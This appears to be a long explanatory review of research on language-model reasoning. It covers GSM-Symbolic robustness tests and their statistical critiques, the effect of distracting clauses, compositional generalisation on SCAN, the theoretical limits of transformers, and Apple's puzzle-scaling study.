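| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names, but adding an irrelevant clause lowered them by far the most. The often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% with the clause added.

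On the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Including eight worked variants of the same problem in the prompt made little difference for some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

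### Fifty variants of one problem

The two kinds of change need separate treatment, because the falls from new names and numbers were small enough for chance to matter. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* was an early statistical critique. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems won't score exactly 80 every time. The standard deviation of its score is

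√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

so anything from about 72 to 88 would be ordinary. Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought it noteworthy that Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets of variants differed by more than 12 points, but chance alone could easily produce such a gap. The score on the 100 original problems is just as uncertain.

The 5,000 variants are also less informative than 5,000 separate problems. If a model misunderstands a problem about bus timetables, it will probably fail most of that problem's 50 variants for the same reason. Treating those failures as independent makes the average look much more certain than it is.

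Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for this when they retested 20 of the open models. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each problem its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · V + uₜ

Here a is the language model's general level, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and uₜ is how much easier or harder problem t is than average. The main quantity is b, the effect of being a variant after accounting for the problem's difficulty. To see how much b depended on the particular 100 problems, Długosz and colleagues re-estimated it 2,000 times, each time on 100 problems drawn at random from the set, allowing repeats. They called the effect significant if b had the same sign in more than 97.5% of the usable draws.

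Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. With 20 models, chance alone would produce about one such result.

This does not prove that the other 12 were unaffected, since a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a fall of a few points. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals, but this is weaker evidence of a real fall than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the falls are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

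### Larger numbers, old questions and wrong sums

The original problems seem to have been slightly easier. A critique in ICLR Blogposts examined the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, a problem about toys. The original problem had 62 toys, but the template drew totals between 100 and 500, so it could not have produced the original. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. If the template is typical, that 4.5-point difference accounts for most of the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

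Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers did not grow much. They measured the numerical load of each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a question with 44 and 58 scores 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores 5.4. When they added this measure to the mixed model, four of the eight significant effects stopped being significant.

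Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt, and the effect differed across the eight models. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when the examples were worded differently, but not when it wrote a short program and Python did the calculations, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2B recovered when the examples began by listing the given quantities, so it may have been confusing which number belonged to what. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did worse on the variants only with the original prompt, which they attribute to patterns learned in training. These explanations are guesses based on the models' answers, because nobody examined the models' internal workings.

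Memorisation is hard to rule out because GSM8K is public, and some of its questions were probably in models' training data. Changing the numbers in a question stops a model from reciting a memorised answer, but the model may still recall the solution steps and apply them to the new numbers. Only unpublished problems avoid this, which is why some newer tests keep their questions secret.

The reanalysis covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and leaves out the irrelevant clauses. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 only the altered version. The pairs came from the same 100 templates, so a few awkward templates could account for most of the 18.

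Haiku was no more robust when it wrote code and had a computer run it. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when it wrote one program per problem and by 1.4 when it worked step by step, and the differences between the methods were not significant. In one problem, a man writes two letters a week to each of three pen pals, at five pages a letter and six minutes a page. The correct answer is that he spends three hours a week writing. With step-by-step code, Haiku answered six hours every time it was given the original version, apparently because it also counted the letters he received. The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but Haiku had set up the wrong calculation, which is a reasoning error that running code can't fix.

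### Is the extra clause really irrelevant?

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by more than chance or large numbers in the problems could explain. But a reader might reasonably assume that a clause matters because the problem includes it, even if the writer considered it irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this objection. Apple never released its set of irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, which gave them 945 usable problems. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o all did worse on these problems, by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

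Some of the rejected clauses were plainly unfair. In one, officials had reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and confirmed them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which could change his score. One of the clauses that passed was about a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the problem.

The filter may have made the test too easy, however. Other language models can probably also ignore the clauses that GPT-5.5 finds obviously irrelevant, so the filter may have removed the hard cases along with the unfair ones. When Opus did the sorting instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the two models often disagreed, but the falls in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero. The objection also doesn't cover every failure in the original study, such as the problem about Liam, where last year's prices have no bearing on what he should pay now.

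In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) separated the effect of a tempting clause from that of extra text. They wrote a tempting clause for each problem and checked a sample by hand to make sure the clause didn't change the answer. They also wrote neutral filler, with and without the same numbers. The table shows how many points three open models lost with each addition, compared with the problem alone.

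| Added to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without numbers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Clause that adds a real step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Tempting but irrelevant clause | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra length barely reduced accuracy. Irrelevant numbers reduced it somewhat, but most of the drop came from clauses that only seemed to require a calculation. All three models were more accurate when the clause did require one. Qu and Gomes deliberately chose clauses plausible enough to distract, so a few may also have been ambiguous.

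Qu and Gomes then looked for where Llama goes wrong. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A solver must strip away the story, plan the operations, (x − y − z) · u, put in the numbers, (16 − 3 − 4) · 2, and calculate the answer, 18. Qu and Gomes took problems where a tempting clause had led to a wrong answer and ran Llama on them again. One layer at a time, they replaced its internal activity for the question with its activity for the filler version, which it had solved. Up to layer 22 of 80, the replacement fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 it had almost no effect, so the wrong answer must have become fixed between those layers.

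Other experiments had located the planning of operations in those same layers. When the researchers switched off 297 of the components there that respond to the tempting clause, Llama's accuracy on problems it normally solved fell to 2%, while switching off the same number elsewhere barely affected it. In 91% of the failures the researchers examined, Llama had interpreted the problem correctly but applied the wrong operations or left some out.

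This evidence suggests that a distracted model reads the problem correctly and can do the arithmetic, but plans the wrong calculation. That supports part of the critics' case, because choosing the operations is the part of solving a word problem that most resembles reasoning. The evidence fits less well with their claim that models only match patterns, because Llama plans correctly in 95% of the problems without the distracting clause.

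### Paraphrases, typos and layout

Much smaller changes than adding a tempting clause could make older models fail. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites one finding that format changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task, and another that reordering the premises of deduction problems lowered accuracy by over 30%.

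In an August 2026 study, Golsefid altered the 100 problems that underlie GSM-Symbolic, at up to five levels of severity, and gave the resulting 4,473 tests to four models. The scores below are percentages. The first row is ordinary accuracy, and in the other rows, heavily altered questions count for more.

| Version | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
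| Paraphrased | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspelt or garbled | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

The two stronger models lost at most 2.6 points from any of these changes. GPT-4o-mini handled paraphrases well but lost more than 20 points from irrelevant sentences and longer backgrounds, while phi4-mini, a small open model, had trouble mainly with misspellings. All four models also did worse when the question came with contradictory instructions.

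An AI judge checked that the irrelevant sentences were irrelevant, so these results resemble the filtered ones in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. The contrast between OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini is also evidence that sensitivity to wording is not a fixed property of language models.

### Searching for the hardest version

Most of these tests pick variants roughly at random. Random noise rarely makes an image classifier err, but a deliberately chosen change of the same size does, and something similar may be true of word problems. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the variants that a model was most likely to get wrong. They recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote correct answers to variants of a problem. The further its activity on a new variant was from that record, the more likely its answer was to be wrong. They then changed the names and numbers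 in a template one slot at a time, keeping the variants that produced activity furthest from the record.

Accuracy fell up to five times as far on the variants found by the search as on random ones, so an average over random variants can make a model look more robust than it is. But the search doesn't separate faulty reasoning from other errors. Answers at a medium distance mostly contained small arithmetic errors, and only the most distant ones often went badly wrong. The models tested were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, all well behind the leading models of 2026.

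There is little evidence from harder mathematics for newer models. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, announced a competition to predict when a model that answers a question correctly will still do so after the question is changed. In their examples, GPT-5.2 solved an olympiad geometry problem in 100% of attempts as written and 60% after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem fell from 60% to 30% when typos were added. If the round figures come from ten attempts per version, Gemini went from six successes to three, which could easily be chance. They picked these cases to show that their changes can mislead strong models, and each concerns a single problem, so we can't tell from them how often such drops happen. AI companies have also released stronger models since then.

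### Questions that have no answer

A robust model should distinguish changes that affect the answer from those that don't. If someone removes a necessary fact from a problem, a model that recognises the problem only by its resemblance to others may still give a number.

Golsefid included 389 questions that had become unanswerable in one of five ways. GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 0 (a confident answer) to 1 (an explicit rejection of the question). The table gives the range of average grades across the four models, as percentages.

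| Why the question has no answer | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95 |
| It cites made-up evidence | 78–90 |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74 |
| It concerns something that does not exist | 33–67 |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8 for three models, 47 for phi4-mini |

In a problem with an impossible premise, Oliver might pick 44 kiwis and give away 60 of them. The models usually did the arithmetic instead of objecting. Skill at ordinary problems did not help, since phi4-mini, the weakest of the four, did best. The prompt's request for a final number may have encouraged the models to give one, but the same prompt didn't stop them from declining to answer when information was missing. Also, a single AI judge graded the answers, and nobody had checked its grades against human ones.

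One possible explanation is that models notice a flaw only when it blocks the calculation. A model can't add up Oliver's kiwis without Saturday's number, but it can calculate 44 − 60 even though the result makes no sense as an answer. A missing condition in an olympiad problem may be just as easy to overlook. Štefánik and colleagues report that Qwen3.5, an open model, solved one olympiad problem in every attempt but handled an unanswerable version correctly only 10% of the time.

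## Can neural networks apply a rule to new combinations and longer inputs?

Someone who understands "walk twice" and then learns the verb "skip" can also follow "skip twice". Critics of deep learning have long argued that neural networks can't do this reliably, because they learn statistical patterns instead of rules that hold for any word and any length. Experiments with small networks, trained from scratch on controlled data, support part of this claim. These networks often fail to learn the rule with ordinary training, but different training can make a network of the same design follow it, at least within the range covered by that training.

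### The systematicity argument

The classic version of the criticism is the 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People's thoughts come in families. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
2. This is true of every human mind, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbolic systems explain it. They build the thought from parts, as loves(John, Mary), and a system that has those parts can also build loves(Mary, John).
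4. Neural networks don't explain it. A network may represent each sentence as a whole, so nothing guarantees that a network with one thought has the other.
5. Neural networks therefore can't explain human thought, except as a way of implementing a symbolic system.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically. They imagine minds whose language has four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored the four as a list would use the language perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every such mind has all four sentences rather than only three. Critics of deep learning usually make a different claim, that networks will fail on new combinations. Experiments can test that claim directly, but even perfect scores would not settle the original argument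 about why minds are systematic.

Some defenders of neural networks replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates his point with a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that has separate symbols for John, Mary and loves, but whose program might never produce "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a programmer would have to add a special restriction to block that sentence, and that without one a symbolic system is systematic by default. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that networks aren't automatically systematic, and proposed a design that would make them so.

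### Who chases whom

Smolensky's design deals with variable binding, which in language means keeping track of which word fills which role. Suppose a network represents "cats" by the numbers (2, 1) and "dogs" by (1, 3), and represents a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (3, 4), so the network represents them identically. It could have a separate unit for every combination of word and role, such as "cats" as subject, but then it would have to learn each word again in each role.

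A symbolic program can set subject = cats and object = dogs, then apply any rule about the subject to whatever word has been assigned to it. Critics think networks need symbols because ordinary units and weights provide no obvious way to make such temporary assignments. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of unification, which efficiently works out what to substitute for the variables in symbolic expressions but is notoriously difficult to implement in a network.

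In 1990 Smolensky proposed giving each role its own list of numbers as well. The network multiplies every number for a word by every number for its role, arranges the results in a grid and adds up the grids. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 1 |
| Second number | 1 | 3 |

In "dogs chase cats", the two columns swap. Multiplying the grid by (1, 0) recovers the subject for any word, even one that has never been a subject before. Mathematicians call the multiplication that builds the grid a tensor product.

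Networks not designed this way seem to learn something similar. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reverse lists of letters, then fitted a tensor-product formula to the numbers each network used to represent a list. When they replaced these numbers with the formula's, the network still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists correctly in all ten runs. The formula failed when it recorded which letters were present but not their positions. The full formula worked about as well for networks of other designs and for other list tasks.

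McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of structure in seven language models. By editing a model's internal numbers, they could move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This suggests the models combine words and roles in a regular way instead of storing each pair separately.

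The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and the method describes the form of a representation but not how the network computes it. Still, the result undermines the claim that people must build binding into a network by hand. McCoy and colleagues also conclude, as the critics do, that symbolic structure matters for intelligent behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that these networks implement a symbolic system, a possibility they had always accepted.

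### Jump twice

The best-known test of whether networks handle new combinations is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It contains 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They tested many versions of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and was then the leading design for translation, and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

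| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own, other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only on its own, other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks could handle "turn left" because the action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so they had been trained on it in sequences, whereas JUMP occurred only on its own. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A system that had learned the rule for "twice" would not need these extra examples. One network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the simpler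 "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had themselves acknowledged that the training data might give a network no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. An English speaker already knows this. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules either.

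### Practice at learning new words

Six years later the same two researchers, Lake and Baroni, reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a network could meet the challenge. They used a small standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but changed how they trained it. They gave it 100,000 short tasks, each in a different invented language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, and "fep" means "repeat the last colour three times", so "dax fep" is red, red, red. The network receives a few translated examples and has to translate a new phrase, such as "wif fep". Because the words mean something else in the next task, the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to learn how to work out each language's rules from the examples.

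Lake and Baroni then tested the network and 25 people on a language that was new to both. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were correct 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the network's training at about the rate people made them, which makes the close match less striking. But when the most successful version always gave its most likely answer, it got everything right. On the "jump" test from SCAN, the new training cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%.

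Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They wrote 100 new phrases in the test language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none. Its accuracy also depended on details that should be irrelevant. On one phrase, it scored 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, but 16% when that colour was yellow.

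The rules in the training tasks always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat five times" but not for "repeat nine times", or even for "repeat once", which is the identity function again. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that produced four circles, those networks couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either. The researchers didn't give the new tests to people, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

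The 2023 result refutes the claim that a standard network can't use a new word systematically, because the network had no added symbolic component. Three of the critics' points still stand. Ordinary training did not produce the skill. The training tasks came from grammars, which are symbolic rules, so the researchers supplied the regularity through the data instead of the architecture. Lake and Baroni also accept that the network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it hasn't practised, and it got every item wrong on SCAN's test of longer sequences. They suggest that children also become systematic partly through practice, although children don't practise on 100,000 artificial grammars. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the experiment does not help explain why human minds are always systematic.

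More varied training data has also helped vision models. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that their accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% when features appeared in combinations absent from their training data. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but images of more combinations helped, much as adding "jump" commands to SCAN helped in Lake and Baroni's experiment.

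### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer may also lack the computing steps to handle longer inputs. It processes all the words of an input at once, in a fixed number of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from other positions. A longer input gets more parallel computation but no more layers, so the number of steps performed one after another stays the same.

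Parity is the task of determining whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. A person can read 1011 from left to right and keep a running answer: odd, odd, even, odd. That takes one step per digit, so a transformer with 50 layers can't process a 1,000-digit string this way. It needs a shortcut, such as counting all the 1s in parallel and then checking whether the total is odd.

Theorists find out which shortcuts exist by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. If a transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC⁰.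 One reason is that it can't average evenly over a very long input, because each word's share eventually becomes too small to represent. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC⁰.

Parity lies outside AC⁰ but inside TC⁰. A transformer with fixed precision must therefore get parity wrong on some long enough strings, whatever its weights, but a little extra precision removes this obstacle. Michael Hahn's 2020 impossibility proof for parity covers transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions, and it extends to ordinary transformers only under extra assumptions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) relies on this proof when it describes parity as impossible for transformers at any scale, which is a broader claim than the proof supports.

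Tracking five cups as someone swaps them is harder than parity because no shallow shortcut is known. A transformer that answers in one pass can't do it for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps unless the complexity class TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026.

### Writing the steps down

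A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. For the cups, it can write the new arrangement after each swap. Each step then depends only on the latest arrangement and the next swap, which is easy to handle in one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps relative to the input length, n.

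| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each step the machine takes. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so it adds up the head's past movements to find the current position, looks back to the last time the head was there and reads the symbol it wrote then. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design, so it doesn't apply exactly to commercial models.

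These results support the critics on one point, since no amount of training can make a one-pass transformer solve a problem outside its class at every length. But this limit comes from the transformer's fixed depth rather than a lack of symbols. A circuit of logic gates is entirely symbolic, and it has the same limit if its depth is fixed.

### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In the "jump" test, the same transformer architecture failed almost every command after ordinary training and almost none after the special training, so it could represent the rule even though ordinary training did not teach it.

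A model generalises in length if it handles inputs longer than those in its training data. For example, a network might learn parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, from strings of up to ten digits. The rules "count all the 1s" and "count the 1s among the first ten digits" fit this data equally well, and more strings of the same length won't separate them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) formalises this for a class of transformers. The number of training examples determines how reliably the model identifies the rule, and the length of the examples determines how far it can extrapolate, so a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that success in practice varies from problem to problem, and that larger models or more examples often make no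 difference.

Writing out steps does not guarantee success on longer inputs either. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) compared two kinds of task in which a model tracks something through a series of moves. In the easier kind, exactly one move leads from any state to any other, as when someone turns a dial. Models trained on short examples of these tasks were almost perfect at much greater lengths. In the harder kind, many moves can have the same effect on what is being tracked, as when many different shuffles take a ball from the first cup to the second. On these tasks, the models succeeded only up to a fixed multiple of their training length. The researchers then repeatedly had a model label examples twice as long as those it had trained on and trained it on its own answers. After several rounds, it did as well on the harder tasks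 as on the easier ones.

Commercial models also fail to apply simple rules once the input is long enough. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 language models to count identical items, such as a row of letter a's separated by commas. They recorded the length up to which each model gave the exact number more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths.

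One leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), although a general rule for counting would work equally well for any symbol. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in performance was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They think this is because a model can write "40 so far" but can't easily find the fortieth item again when all the items are identical. With reasoning, the three models they tested on tasks where a model could write down a running value and find its place got up to several times further.

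The failure to count is real but narrow. A person counting a long row of a's without a pencil would also lose their place, and a model that can run code can count them with a one-line program. Dai and Fan leave open whether counting matters for longer practical tasks.

### Are networks "essentially propositional"?

In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb described current neural networks as "essentially a propositional system". Propositional logic treats a statement such as "John loves Mary" as a single unit that is true or false. First-order logic represents the two people and the relation between them separately, so it can express general rules such as "everyone who loves somebody is happy". According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, networks can represent propositional logic and parts of first-order logic, but not all of first-order logic. John McCarthy had earlier called this limitation "propositional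 fixation".

This description fits the network that Marcus trained on the identity function in 1997. It had separate weights for each digit, so it could represent "copy every digit" only as a separate rule for each position.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it isn't confined to such a list. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that even a restricted type of transformer can recognise every pattern definable in a rich part of first-order logic, where variables stand for positions in the input. For example, it can check whether every 1 in a string of any length has a 0 somewhere after it. This is less than d'Avila Garcez and Lamb had in mind, because checking a formula against one string is easier than drawing conclusions about arbitrary objects. But a transformer that can write out as many steps as it likes can simulate any Turing machine, including one that runs a theorem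 prover for full first-order logic. So the 2020 statement does not hold as a limit on what networks can represent when the network is a transformer that writes out its steps.

The neurosymbolic critique holds up better as a description of what networks tend to learn. The network that could repeat a colour five times but not nine had learned something closer to a list of cases than a rule for every number. Whether adding symbols would fix this depends on which feature of symbolic systems matters, and supporters of hybrids don't yet know. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Dhayalkar lists discrete variables, program-like schemas and explicit binding as the candidates, and warns that a symbolic vocabulary that fits the problem badly can make generalisation more brittle.

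## Do large reasoning models break down on harder problems?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. Later work confirmed part of this result but found that some of the reported failures came from puzzles that had no solution. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settle other famous open problems in mathematics, yet the strongest models still fell short of professional standards on ordinary research work. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to where models fail. Task length also matters, as does whether anything catches their mistakes along the way.

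### Puzzles that grow

Researchers can't gradually raise the difficulty of most mathematics benchmarks. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, therefore used four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, and in blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, under rules about who may stay with whom.

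"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. A program checked every move of each solution. On small puzzles, the ordinary models were at least as accurate as the reasoning models and wrote far less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Both kinds fell to zero accuracy on large puzzles, though the reasoning models reached that point at larger sizes.

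Other results suggested that the output limit alone didn't explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less, although they were well below that limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help them solve larger versions. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones.

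### Why ten disks need 1,023 moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The solver may move one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks to the third peg, the solver has to move the top n − 1 to the middle peg, move the largest disk across, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

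T(n) = 2 · T(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and that its mistakes are independent. Since one illegal move spoils the solution, it completes the puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

For ten disks and a model that is right on 99.9% of moves, this is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

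| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

The model in the third column is equally accurate on every move, but a chart of its success rate against the number of disks would drop steeply between five and ten because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A small improvement in accuracy per move can make much longer solutions possible. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves has an even chance of completing about 690 moves without an error, and one that is right on 99.99% has an even chance of completing about 6,900.

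Compounding error explains why the algorithm didn't help, since a model can know the rule and still make a mistake when applying it hundreds of times. But the explanation is incomplete, because real mistakes are not independent. A model that loses track of the disks will keep making bad moves, while one that notices an error may correct it. Compounding also can't explain the failure at river crossing, where a model that got 99% of moves right would complete 11 in a row about 90% of the time.

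Whether a mistake at move 400 counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how "reasoning" is defined. Most people would also make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves without disks in front of them, though critics can fairly reply that an ordinary computer program would not.

### A joke with some good points

The most widely shared rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was partly a joke. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanked the language model Claude Opus "for doing the bulk of the writing". The paper's objections still deserve an answer, though they vary in quality.

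One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to avoid running out. At roughly ten tokens a move, a full solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. They would reach that limit at about 13 disks, well after the collapse. Some models did cut their lists short and write that the pattern continued, and a program that checks moves counts this as a failure. This may account for some of the zeros and some of the drop in effort, but it can't account for illegal moves.

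The objection about river crossing is much stronger. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. Apple's test included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them, so even a model that recognised the puzzle as impossible would have scored zero. But the puzzle can be solved with three pairs, so this flaw doesn't explain the failures on the smallest puzzles.

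Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and they succeeded. He took this as evidence that they understood the puzzle and that Apple had measured their ability to write out moves instead of their reasoning. The models certainly knew the rule, but the program is only a few lines long and a stock exercise in programming textbooks, so they may have recalled it without working anything out.

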